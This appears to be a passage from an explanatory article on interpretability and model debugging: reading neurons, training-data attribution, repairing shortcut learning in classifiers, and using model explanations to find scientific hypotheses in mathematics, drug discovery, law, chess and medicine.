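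SAEs therefore seem most useful in debugging when developers have only a strange symptom, because the list of active units may suggest a cause. This can fail, as it did with the odd natural behaviours that Karvonen and colleagues collected. If developers already suspect a fault and can collect examples of it, a probe will probably detect it better than an SAE.

### Are individual neurons already readable?

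Researchers developed SAEs and replacement models because they thought individual neurons were too muddled to read. On October 15, 2026, Nick Cammarata of the startup Goodfire published an essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, arguing that this view was largely a mistake. Cammarata had helped establish it, partly through a 2020 paper about a neuron in an image classifier that responded to both cats and cars. In the new essay, Cammarata proposes that the neuron responds to V shapes. It also reacts to the faces of foxes and the corners of pool tables, and round shapes suppress it. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, a revision on October 30 clarified that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, whose common feature is the V shape.

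The essay calls this pattern *recursive generalization*. A neuron starts with one meaning and develops related ones from it. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Under superposition, by contrast, a neuron's meanings could be unrelated.

*I Can See Everything* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, in which Cammarata estimated that about 90% of "neuron poles" have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron, and the two sides can mean different things. Another 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. For the much older GPT-2 XL, Hindustan Times reports that Cammarata found one main meaning for about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons. In 2023, Cammarata's earlier project at OpenAI had interpreted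 1.7% of that model's neurons.

As Mowshowitz points out, the jump from 1.7% to 90% does not measure progress. The two figures come from different models and are based on different standards for what counts as understanding a neuron. A looser standard would raise the percentage even if nobody had learned anything new about the neurons.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, made a similar criticism. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) quotes Nanda as calling the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Nanda thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. Nanda also worries that researchers can't guarantee a complete account of what a neuron does. For example, a neuron for pointed objects might have a quite different role when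 another neuron is also active.

A stricter test would measure how well someone else could use the labels to predict each neuron's activity on new text. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina ran this test on small language models and found that labels for ordinary dense neurons did only a little better than guessing. Cammarata argues that larger models have narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, so labels for Qwen3-32B's neurons could do much better.

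Independent work supports the more modest claim that neurons are a usable starting point. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that a language model's neurons give as sparse a description of its computation as SAE units do, and introduced a method for tracing circuits directly from neurons. Developers who use this method don't have to train an autoencoder first or wonder whether an explanation reflects the autoencoder instead of the model.

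Even if Cammarata's percentages are right, they don't mean that developers can explain 90% of a model's faults. Suppose a fault depends on 50 neuron poles, and each has a 3% chance of being one that nobody understands. If those chances are independent, developers have only a 22% chance (0.97⁵⁰) of understanding all 50. They may not need to understand them all, since they would already have a good lead if the fault disappeared when they ablated a few well-understood neurons.

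## Tracing a fault to the training data, repairing it and checking the repair

After confirming a fault, engineers have to find the training data that caused it. This is easy for the metal tag, because they can list the tagged X-rays. It is harder if the network keeps missing pneumonia in children, since the cause could be a few hundred wrong labels or a batch of pictures from one scanner. *Training-data attribution* estimates how much each training example affected a given output. The direct way to measure this is to remove an example, retrain the network and see what changes, but doing this for each of 100,000 X-rays would take 100,000 training runs.

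### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, used a tool from statistics to estimate the result without retraining. For a training example *z* and a test case *t*, the influence is

*I*(*z*, *t*) = −∇*L*(*t*)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*)

*L* is the loss, a measure of the model's error on one case. ∇*L*(*z*) lists how quickly the loss on *z* changes as each parameter changes, and ∇*L*(*t*) does the same for the test case. *H*, the Hessian, is a table of the second derivatives of the average training loss, which describe how sharply that loss curves. If it curves steeply in some direction, a single example can't move the parameters far that way, because the loss on the other examples would rise too much. *I* is the rate at which the loss on *t* changes as *z* gets more weight in training. Removing *z* from *n* training examples therefore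 changes the loss on *t* by about −*I*/*n*.

Suppose a model always outputs its one parameter, and its loss is half the squared error. Trained on 100 values with an average of 50, it outputs 50. One of the training values is 90, and the test value is 45. The slope of the loss is 50 − 90 = −40 for the training value and 50 − 45 = 5 for the test value, and *H* is 1, so the influence is −5 × 1 × (−40) = 200. Removing the 90 should therefore lower the test loss by about 200/100 = 2.00. Retraining without it lowers the output to about 49.6 and the test loss by 1.94.

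The exact formula requires too much computation for a large network, on the order of *np*² + *p*³ operations for *n* training examples and *p* parameters. For 10 million parameters, the Hessian has 10¹⁴ entries, which would fill 400 terabytes at four bytes each, and inverting it would take about 10²¹ operations. Koh and Liang avoided building the Hessian by approximating *H*⁻¹∇*L*(*t*) through repeated multiplications, each requiring about as much computation as an ordinary gradient. They then reused the result for every training example.

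On handwritten digits, the estimated effects of removing training examples from a logistic regression closely matched the changes measured by removing them and retraining. Some of the most harmful training pictures had the same label as the test picture, but the model treated them as very different from it, and a search for similar pictures would have missed them.

The influence formula is harder to apply to neural networks. *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) points out that the formula assumes a bowl-shaped loss with a single lowest point. A neural network's loss has many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching one.

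### Newer estimates and how well they match retraining

Some methods leave out the Hessian and compare only the gradients of the training and test examples. *Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) describes another way to reduce computation: developers can calculate gradients on a smaller model and apply the scores to a larger one. Other methods explain a pattern of behaviour instead of one output. In *Concept Influence* (2026), the quantity to explain can be any smooth function of the model's weights, such as its total loss on 100 misdiagnosed children.

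Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) dropped the assumption that training has reached a lowest point. Their method, *MAGIC*, works backwards through the training steps to compute exactly how the final output would respond to a tiny change in each example's weight. Developers have to fix the network's starting weights and the order of the data, so the result describes one network rather than the average of many retrained ones. The training procedure must also be smooth, meaning that small changes in the data have predictable effects. Many standard procedures aren't smooth, but developers can often build a version that is.

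To test such estimates, researchers remove a random set of training examples, retrain the model, and record its loss on a test case. They predict the same loss by adding up the scores of the removed examples. After repeating this for many sets, often 100, they compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. They remove sets rather than single examples because random variation in training can hide the effect of one example. *RL-IF* (2026) reports this problem for models that learn by trial and error.

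In *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) ran a related test for whole stages of training. They retrained the model without one stage and correlated the predicted effects with the actual ones across test cases. The two kinds of correlation aren't directly comparable.

| Estimate | What the researchers left out | Correlation with retraining |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, image classifier | Random 1% of examples | 0.96 |
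| Best earlier methods, same classifier | Random 1% of examples | 0.25 |
| MAGIC, language model with 2 billion parameters | Random 1% of examples | 0.97 |
| Best earlier methods, same language model | Random 1% of examples | No better than guessing |
| Stage scores, photographs of faces | One of three stages | 0.55 to 0.84 |
| Stage scores, online comments | One of three stages | 0.86 to 0.98 |
| Stage scores, chest X-rays | One of three stages | 0.74 to 0.98 |

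MAGIC is a large improvement, but the effect of removing a random 1% of the training data is easier to predict than the effect of removing every tagged X-ray. As *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) explains, these methods assume that the effects of separate examples add up. If the network learns the same shortcut from 10,000 tagged X-rays, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each may get a tiny score even though removing them all would change the network's behavior considerably. Engineers who suspect that a group of examples causes a fault should therefore retrain without the whole group at least once.

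### Regions of training pictures

A high score for a training picture doesn't show which part of the picture mattered. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* combines the two kinds of attribution. It first measures how well a training picture's gradient lines up with the test picture's:

*S* = ∇*L*(*z*) · ∇*L*(*t*) / (‖∇*L*(*z*)‖ × ‖∇*L*(*t*)‖)

It then computes how much *S* would change if each pixel of the training picture changed, which gives a heat map of that picture.

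The researchers put a red square in the corner of every training photograph of a sheep, but not in the photographs of cows. The network then classified many sheep without a square as cows. GradCAM, applied to one of these errors, highlighted the sheep, since the test picture had no square to highlight. The most influential training pictures were sheep with squares, and their heat maps highlighted the square. In the earlier tests on X-rays and dogs, by contrast, influential training examples had revealed a shortcut only when the researcher started from a picture that contained it. The new result is encouraging but doesn't refute the earlier one, because a bright planted square is an easy case.

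The same method can help explain an ordinary mistake. When a network classified a picture of a sheep as a dog, the most harmful training pictures were one of a dalmatian and one of a dog and a sheep together. In the second picture, the heat map highlighted the dog.

The researchers checked the heat maps numerically on 1,000 pairs of training and test pictures. They kept only the top-scoring 20% of each training picture's pixels, trained the network for one more step on the result, and measured the change in loss on the test picture. The loss fell by 0.078 on average, whereas it rose by 0.083 when they kept a random 20% of the pixels. The heat maps therefore contain information about the effect of one further training step, but the experiment didn't test what would have happened if the pixels had been missing from the start of training.

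### Stages of training

Developers often train a model on general data, then on data from their own field, and then adjust it again. To learn which stage introduced a fault, Zhang and colleagues estimate how the final model would have differed without the updates from one stage. They track how each step's change to the weights carries through the rest of training. In the simplest kind of training, a difference *w* in the weights becomes (1 − *ηH*)*w* after one more step, where *η* is the step size and *H* is the Hessian at that point. Their full method also covers momentum and weight decay, two common additions to training. They sum over the steps in a stage to get its score.

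They divided the training of a hair-colour classifier into ten stages and scored each by how much it had increased the classifier's reliance on gender. When they retrained without the two highest-scoring stages, the classifier's outputs followed gender less closely (the log-likelihood of the gender label fell by 0.113). Skipping the stage with the most negative score made the outputs follow gender more closely.

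The possible error grows exponentially with the number of steps that follow a stage, so early stages are usually the hardest to judge. The method also needs a record of the whole training run, and nobody has shown that it works for the largest models. When the researchers scattered poisoned examples evenly through training, the scores distinguished the poisoned batches less clearly. A fault from one new data supplier is therefore easier to trace than one spread throughout the training data.

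### Measuring a repair by group

Before repairing a shortcut, engineers should group their test cases by class and by whether the shortcut is present. The X-rays form four groups: sick with a tag, sick without one, healthy with a tag and healthy without one. *Worst-group accuracy* is the network's accuracy on the group where it is lowest.

Overall accuracy can hide both the fault and the repair. Suppose 95% of cases are in the majority groups, where the shortcut works. The network gets 98% of these cases right and 40% of the rest, so its overall accuracy is 0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 40 = 95.1%. A repair that lowers majority accuracy to 96% but more than doubles minority accuracy, to 85%, raises overall accuracy only to 95.5%. A different change that raised majority accuracy to 98.5% and left minority accuracy at 40% would bring the overall figure to 95.6%, so a team that chose by overall accuracy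 would keep the shortcut.

Measuring a model's performance on a small group reliably takes a larger test set. If only 50 of 1,000 test cases belong to the minority, a rate of 85% measured on those cases has a 95% confidence interval of about ten percentage points either way.

### Five kinds of repair

If wrong labels caused the fault, engineers can correct or delete them and retrain. A shortcut usually comes from an imbalance in the training data. Suppose a training set has pictures of 392 sick patients with tags, 392 healthy patients without tags, eight sick patients without tags and eight healthy patients with tags. The engineers can discard pictures until every group has eight, which leaves 32 out of 800, or count each minority picture 49 times. The second option keeps all the data, but the network may memorise the 16 minority pictures.

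*Deep feature reweighting* assumes that the network has already learned to recognise the disease and only gives the shortcut too much weight at the end:

1. Freeze every layer except the last.
2. Build a small training set with the same number of pictures from each group, preferably pictures the network hasn't seen.
3. Retrain the last layer on that set.

*Group DRO* (distributionally robust optimisation) aims to minimise the largest of the groups' average losses, instead of the average over all cases:

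1. Compute the loss for each group.
2. Give more weight to groups whose losses have been high.
3. Update the whole network to reduce the weighted total, and repeat.

A network can reach a low loss on a tiny group by memorising it, so developers add strong weight decay, which keeps the parameters small, and stop training early.

*P-ClArC* removes the shortcut from the network's internal activity:

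1. Within one class, compare the activity *h* at some layer for pictures with and without the shortcut, and find the direction *v*, of length 1, that separates them.
2. Compute *m*, the average activity for pictures without the shortcut.
3. Replace *h* with *h* − [*v* · (*h* − *m*)]*v* for every picture.
4. If necessary, retrain the later layers.

For example, if *h* is (5, 2), *v* is (1, 0) and *m* is (1, 3), the new activity is (1, 2). Every picture now has the same value along *v*, so later layers can't use it to tell tagged pictures from untagged ones. If *v* also carries information about the disease, that information is lost too. A related method, *RR-ClArC*, retrains the network instead of editing the activity, with a penalty on how strongly the network's output responds to changes along *v*.

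*Counterfactual knowledge distillation* (CFKD) creates the missing examples:

1. For each training picture, generate a small, realistic change that flips the network's answer.
2. Ask an expert whether the correct answer has changed as well.
3. If it hasn't, add the new picture to the training set with its original label.
4. Retrain the network on the larger set.

Drawing a tag on a healthy patient's X-ray would add an example to the small group of healthy patients with tags. CFKD needs no group labels and can work even when a group is empty.

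When engineers know where the shortcut is in each picture, they can make such examples by cutting and pasting. *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) introduced SPIRE, a method that adds or removes objects until the shortcut no longer predicts the label. For example, it turns groups of 90, 10, 10 and 90 pictures into four groups of 90.

### The 2026 reproducibility study

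In April 2026, Delzer and Bender compared the last five named methods, apart from SPIRE, on the same faulty image classifiers. They wanted to see what happens when data is scarce and the shortcut is very strong, as it may be in medicine. They used five collections of pictures:

- Squares: is a small square dark or bright? The shortcut is the brightness of the background.
- Smiling: is a person smiling? The shortcut is how opaque a watermark is.
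- Blond: is a person blond? The shortcut is gender.
- Camelyon17: does a tissue sample contain breast cancer? The shortcut is the colour tint of each hospital's pictures.
- Follicles: is an ovarian follicle growing? The shortcut is its size.

For each of the first four, they made two training collections of 1,000 pictures. In the symmetric version, the shortcut matched the label in 98% of the pictures in each class. In the asymmetric version, the split was 98% to 2% in one class and even in the other. Each minority group had eight pictures for training and two for *validation* (choosing between versions of a model). Follicles kept its natural imbalance.

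Overall accuracy hid the faults. The classifier for symmetric Camelyon17 correctly classified 99% of the validation images, but only 55.3% of a balanced test set and 9.2% of its worst group.

The table shows percentage accuracy after repair, when the researchers supplied the correct group labels to every method that needed them. The first figure in each cell is the average over the four groups, and the second is for the worst group.

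| Case | No repair | Last layer | Group DRO | P-ClArC | RR-ClArC | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | 51.1 / 1.8 | 52.1 / 4.8 | 61.3 / 50.3 | 78.6 / 37.3 | 79.6 / 53.6 | 94.5 / 88.3 |
| Squares, asymmetric | 68.1 / 12.0 | 73.9 / 50.0 | 77.1 / 58.8 | 85.2 / 63.0 | 92.4 / 81.0 | 91.5 / 78.0 |
| Smiling, symmetric | 51.3 / 7.3 | 57.5 / 34.1 | 56.3 / 4.8 | 65.9 / 27.6 | 68.7 / 32.6 | 79.6 / 51.2 |
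| Smiling, asymmetric | 59.4 / 1.0 | 58.2 / 1.5 | 64.0 / 42.7 | 65.6 / 14.3 | 80.5 / 65.4 | 86.6 / 84.4 |
| Blond, symmetric | 72.7 / 38.2 | 73.1 / 35.8 | 73.0 / 39.4 | 74.4 / 38.8 | 74.5 / 55.8 | 79.1 / 52.1 |
| Blond, asymmetric | 76.2 / 40.6 | 76.9 / 41.8 | 77.2 / 43.0 | 77.1 / 55.8 | 78.6 / 66.1 | 87.2 / 67.9 |
| Camelyon17, symmetric | 55.3 / 9.2 | 63.2 / 23.0 | 72.6 / 53.9 | 72.1 / 62.6 | 81.3 / 68.7 | 78.7 / 45.9 |
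| Camelyon17, asymmetric | 75.4 / 42.1 | 81.8 / 60.5 | 81.0 / 75.6 | 81.5 / 65.3 | 75.1 / 54.9 | 75.4 / 36.2 |
| Follicles | 72.5 / 48.1 | 82.7 / 70.8 | 79.2 / 66.7 | 76.6 / 66.7 | 79.8 / 66.7 | 83.9 / 66.7 |
| Mean of the nine cases | 64.7 / 22.3 | 68.8 / 35.8 | 71.3 / 48.4 | 75.2 / 47.9 | 78.9 / 60.5 | 84.1 / 63.4 |

Delzer and Bender class the last three methods as explanation-based, and those generally did better. CFKD had the highest group average in six of the nine cases. Its lead was smaller on worst-group accuracy, where it came first in four cases and RR-ClArC in three. Group DRO did about as well as P-ClArC on that measure. CFKD failed completely on asymmetric Camelyon17, where it lowered worst-group accuracy. The researchers couldn't tell why from the generated pictures, because it is hard to judge whether such a picture is realistic without expert knowledge of tissue samples.

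Engineers rarely have group labels, so Delzer and Bender repeated the test with labels from SpRAy, which clusters heat maps. In four of the nine cases they got no usable labels. Automatic clustering almost never worked, so they picked out the clusters by eye, already knowing what the shortcut was. On symmetric Smiling, only 20% of the pictures that SpRAy assigned to one minority group belonged there. SpRAy sometimes found a pattern other than the shortcut, such as a black bar across some tissue samples or the background colour behind a face.

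In the five remaining cases, the group averages were:

| Method | Correct labels | SpRAy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer | 69.6% | 65.7% |
| Group DRO | 71.0% | 70.2% |
| P-ClArC | 77.6% | 74.3% |
| RR-ClArC | 79.1% | 75.8% |
| CFKD (needs no labels) | 85.0% | 85.0% |

Without repair, the average for these cases was 63.7%, so repair helped on the whole even with poor labels. But RR-ClArC's results became erratic. On Follicles, its score fell from 79.8% to 68.8%, below that of the unrepaired classifier.

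Much of this inconsistency came from choosing between versions of a repaired model. With two validation pictures in a minority group, the measured accuracy can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. If a repair leaves the network guessing on both minority groups, it will still classify all four of their validation pictures correctly one time in 16, so about six of 100 such versions would score 100% on both groups. P-ClArC and RR-ClArC have many settings to try, which makes such luck more likely. On Follicles, the version of P-ClArC selected by validation scored 76.6% on the test set, although changing only how it computed the shortcut direction would have given 81.1%.

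### How fair the comparison was

The study isn't an independent test of CFKD. Bender was lead author on the 2023 paper that introduced CFKD and supplied the Follicles pictures, and Delzer co-authored a 2025 paper on the method. This doesn't make the results wrong, and the study reports CFKD's failure plainly.

Some design choices also favoured CFKD. A second network, trained on balanced data, took the place of a human expert and gave CFKD information that the other methods lacked. A real expert might be as accurate, but would have to judge thousands of pictures, since the program generated four for every original.

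Last-layer retraining had no new pictures and mostly used 32 that the classifier had already memorised, so it had little left to learn. On Follicles, where it had 93 pictures per group, it raised the group average by ten points. Group DRO normally trains a network from scratch, but here it had to repair a finished one. An engineer with a few hundred new pictures from each group should try last-layer retraining first, because it takes minutes and has few settings to get wrong. CFKD is a better candidate when minority examples are almost impossible to find and an expert is available.

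### Checking the repair

The first check on a repair is to repeat the edits that confirmed the fault. When Plumb and colleagues hid the people in pictures, a classifier changed its answer about tennis rackets 63% of the time. It recognised 86.6% of rackets in pictures with people and 41.2% in pictures without them. A repair should reduce both the share of changed answers and the gap in accuracy. The accuracy figures should come from unedited pictures, because a network trained on edited ones may have learned to recognise the editing.

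The engineers should then test the network on data from a different source. SPIRE lowered average precision on the original collection of photographs from 64.1% to 63.7%. On two outside collections that show objects in unusual settings, it raised the score from 38.9% to 41.3% on one and from 20.3% to 20.7% on the other. These gains are small, but the repaired model hadn't trained on either collection. The obvious test for the X-ray network is to use X-rays from a third hospital where nobody uses tags.

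A repair can also replace one shortcut with another. If engineers hide people behind grey boxes only in pictures that contain a racket, a grey box perfectly predicts a racket. SPIRE reduces this risk, where it can, by adding equal numbers of edited pictures with and without the object. The X-ray network might start relying on the texture of the film, since many other parts of an X-ray also reveal the hospital. The engineers should therefore compute and group the heat maps again, and compare accuracy at each hospital separately.

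Finally, they should check whether the network has lost any abilities. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) planted a pattern in pictures of one of ten classes. The faulty network correctly classified 100% of that class's pictures with the pattern and 94.4% of those without it. The repair method P-ClArC nearly closed this gap, but only by reducing both figures to about 17%. Overall accuracy fell from 94.0% to 88.3%, so someone checking only that figure could easily miss that the network now barely recognised the class.

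Yang and colleagues' method changes the weights of selected layers so that a picture with the pattern produces the same activity as a cleaned copy. Using a single cleaned picture, it reduced the gap to 1.9 points and kept accuracy on the affected class above 94%. P-ClArC had improved the group average in all nine of Delzer and Bender's cases, so its failure here doesn't show that it is generally a bad method. A repair that worked on one network may not be safe on another, so engineers should compare the accuracy of every class before and after the repair.

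## Using explanations to find hypotheses worth study

Engineers repair a model when it relies on a pattern unrelated to its task. But sometimes an unexpected pattern is a real one that nobody knew about. A model that predicts well must be using some regularity in its data, and an approximate explanation can suggest where researchers should look for it.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) give a simple illustration in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*. Suppose mathematicians record the number of vertices, number of edges, volume and surface area of many solids with flat faces, and train a model to predict the number of faces. A good attribution would give almost no weight to volume and surface area. The mathematicians would then look for a formula that uses only vertices and edges, and soon find Euler's formula, faces = edges − vertices + 2. For example, a cube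 has 12 edges and 8 vertices, so it has 12 − 8 + 2 = 6 faces. They would still have to prove the formula, because the model has seen only examples.

The procedure has four steps:

1. **Predict.** Show that the model beats chance on cases it didn't train on. If it doesn't, there may still be a pattern that this model couldn't learn.
2. **Explain.** Find out which inputs, or which parts of the model's internal activity, account for the predictions.
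3. **State a hypothesis without mentioning the model.** "Faces equal edges minus vertices plus two" is a hypothesis about solids. "The network gives edges a high score" is only a statement about the network.
4. **Test the hypothesis** by proof, by experiment or on new data that played no part in the earlier steps.

The last step, testing the hypothesis by proof or experiment, works even if the explanation was unfaithful, because an unfaithful attribution can't make a false conjecture provable or an inactive drug kill bacteria.

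### Tests by proof

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with *invariants*, quantities that stay the same however the loop bends. Some invariants are geometric, such as the volume of the space around the knot, measured in a curved geometry. Others are algebraic, such as the signature, a whole number. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics, and Davies and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between them.

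They trained a small neural network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric invariants. It was right for 78% of the knots they had held back, against a baseline of 25%. To see which invariants mattered, they measured how sensitive the network's loss *L* was to each input *xᵢ*, averaged over many knots:

*rᵢ* = average of |∂*L*/∂*xᵢ*|

Three numbers stood out: a length *λ* and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number *μ*, which together describe the shape of a tube-like region around the knot. A new network given only these three numbers was as accurate as the original, so the researchers no longer had to rely on the attribution alone.

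After plotting the three numbers against the signature, the mathematicians combined them into a new quantity, the *natural slope*:

slope = Re(*λ*/*μ*) = *λ* × Re(*μ*) / |*μ*|²

Here Re means the real part of a complex number. A straight-line model that used only the slope also reached 78%, and the slope was roughly twice the signature. For example, one knot with 12 crossings has *λ* = 27.72 and *μ* = −1.28 + 0.51*i*, which gives a slope of −18.6. Its signature is −8, and twice that is −16.

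The researchers then conjectured that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is at most a constant times the knot's volume, plus another constant. This was consistent with several large datasets, including about 1.7 million knots with up to 16 crossings and a million random larger ones. But the researchers also built about 36,000 unusual knots to look for counterexamples, and some of these showed that the conjecture was false.

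Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, proved a corrected version. For every hyperbolic knot *K* (the large family that has this geometry),

|2*σ*(*K*) − slope(*K*)| < *c* × vol(*K*) / inj(*K*)³

where *σ* is the signature, vol is the volume, and inj, the injectivity radius, measures how narrow the space around the knot gets at its tightest point. The constant *c* is at least 0.234, and the researchers think 0.3 may be enough. The millions of agreeing examples had not included enough knots with very tight spots.

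A second project from the same collaboration used explanations to study a much harder object. A forty-year-old conjecture holds that an unlabeled graph connecting two permutations is enough to compute a certain polynomial associated with the pair. Some of these graphs have 362,880 nodes, too many for anyone to develop an intuition for them. A neural network predicted the polynomial's coefficients with 63% to 98% accuracy. When the researchers gave it a smaller part of the graph that earlier work had suggested, its accuracy was 95.6% to 99%.

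For each graph, they then picked out the 1% of nodes with the highest attributions and counted the types of edges among them. One type, called extremal reflections, was more common than expected by chance, and remained so when they retrained the network ten times. They had not given the network the edges' types. The mathematicians hadn't expected this pattern, and it led them to a way of splitting each graph into two simpler parts. They proved that one such split always gives the right polynomial, conjectured that every such split does, and checked the conjecture on about three million graphs.

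### Tests in the laboratory

In December 2023 Felix Wong and colleagues at MIT published a search for antibiotics against *Staphylococcus aureus*, including MRSA, the strains that resist common antibiotics. They tested 39,312 compounds to see which ones stopped the bacteria from growing. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds. They also trained other networks to predict whether a compound would harm human cells. Then they scored 12,076,365 more molecules.

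For molecules that looked effective and safe, a search program cut away atoms and bonds, looking for a small fragment that the network would still score highly. The researchers called this fragment the *rationale*. It resembles a sufficient set of features but doesn't guarantee the network's prediction. Molecules that share a rationale form a possible new class of antibiotics, and chemists can test the hypothesis that compounds containing the fragment will stop the bacteria from growing.

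The researchers tested 283 compounds in the laboratory and found that active ones were more common in the classes that came from rationales. One class worked against MRSA and another group of drug-resistant bacteria, and it reduced MRSA infections in mice. Wong told MIT News that the compounds appear to attack bacteria by disrupting the electrochemical gradient across the cell membrane, which bacteria need to produce energy, without doing much damage to human cells.

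This is good evidence for the chemical hypothesis, but the compounds are a long way from being medicines. Abduljalil, Ataide and Kwan (2026), in *Antibacterial Drug Discovery*, note that in traditional drug development about 90% of candidate molecules fail before or during the first phase of human trials.

### Tests of human judgement

Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), in *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, looked for an unknown influence on how judges in Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, decide whether to jail defendants until their trials. A neural network that saw only the defendants' mug shots accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in these decisions, meaning the variation that all the available information together could predict. If that information could predict 10% of the total variation, the mug shots alone would predict up to 5%.

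A heat map would show only where on a face to look, so Ludwig and Mullainathan used a second network to generate realistic faces. They then gradually changed each face to raise or lower the predicted chance of jail, showed people pairs of these faces, and asked them to describe the difference. People first noticed how well-groomed the faces looked. When the researchers repeated the exercise with differences in grooming removed, people noticed that some faces were fuller or "heavy-faced". The predicted chance of jail was lower for well-groomed defendants and for those with fuller faces.

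The researchers tested these hypotheses without the network by having other people rate real mug shots for both features and comparing the ratings with the judges' decisions. The features helped predict who went to jail, and this result was not explained by race, other demographic details, or facial traits that psychologists had already studied. The researchers locked away part of the data until the end of the project so that they couldn't adjust their hypotheses to fit it.

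These records can't prove that a neat appearance affects a judge's decision. A well-groomed defendant may also be calmer in court or have more family support, and the judge may be reacting to that. A more direct test would be to give judges identical case files with different versions of the same photograph.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to teach people something a model knew. AlphaZero is a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any person. The researchers compared the line of play it chose in a position with a worse line that it had considered. They looked for a direction *v* in its internal activity, with as few nonzero entries as possible, that satisfied

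*v* · *z*⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻

at every step, where *z*⁺ is the activity on the chosen line and *z*⁻ is the activity on the worse one. Such a direction may stand for a concept behind the choice. Many of these directions are useless or already familiar to chess players, so the researchers filtered them twice:

- **Can another player learn it?** They trained an early, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated the concept and tested it on new ones. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.
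- **Is it new?** They checked whether the direction was easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the remainder.

They expressed each concept as a set of chess puzzles, but never managed to put the concepts fully into words. In one puzzle, White moves a bishop to provoke a small pawn move by Black, then retreats it to the square where a grandmaster would have put it immediately. The seemingly wasteful detour helps White because the moved pawn weakens Black's king so much that White can later give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still have the better position.

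Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved some puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts:

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The evidence that they learned something is fairly good but not overwhelming. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. If studying made no difference, there would be about a 5% chance of at least eight rises among the ten changes. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small because the counts imply at least 0.3.

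It is less clear *what* the grandmasters learned. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the players may have learned only to expect strange moves. When they taught the weaker version of AlphaZero, it learned more from positions chosen for a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. They made no such comparison for the grandmasters, and it would be hard to arrange one with so few world champions.

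### Tests on new patients

In January 2026 Goodfire applied the same idea to medicine in *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*. The model was Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter network that the company Prima Mente trained on human DNA. It reads the DNA sequence and *methylation*, chemical marks that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente added a classifier that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA that cells release into the blood. The samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had the disease.

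Small probes could predict both methylation and DNA fragment length from Pleiades' internal activity. To find out which the classifier used, Goodfire trained a sparse autoencoder and computed attributions for its units. Nine units accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine tracked fragment length. This surprised the researchers, because earlier work had linked Alzheimer's to methylation.

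From this finding, the researchers hypothesized that fragment lengths in certain regions of the genome differ in people with Alzheimer's, a claim that doesn't involve Pleiades. To test it, they fitted a logistic regression to simple measurements of fragment length, such as the average, and applied it to 25 people from a separate study.

| Measurements used | AUC on 25 new people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
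| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Estimated mix of cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

The new group differed from the original in age and in how doctors had made the diagnosis, so it was a real test. But with only 25 people, the interval for fragment length runs from barely better than guessing to nearly perfect, and overlaps heavily with the interval for methylation.

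Even if the pattern is real, it might come from the way the samples were collected. Fragment lengths can change, for example, if blood sits too long before processing. Goodfire also tested the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (0.51), and suggests that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. That is encouraging, but a flaw in the handling of the Alzheimer's samples could produce the same result. Goodfire describes the work as an early proof of concept and says validation in larger groups is under way.

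### Predicting diet from a knee

In 2024 Brandon Hill and colleagues showed that a model can easily appear to make a discovery. They trained neural networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether the patient avoided refried beans or beer. The AUC was 0.63 for beans and 0.73 for beer. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* notes that the bean predictions came with spurious heat maps, and repeats the researchers' warning that such findings need "extraordinary scrutiny".

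Eating beans is unlikely to change how a knee looks on an X-ray. But the patients came from several clinics, and a network can often identify a clinic from its X-rays. Diet varies with region, age, sex and ethnic background, and a network may detect some of these from an X-ray too.

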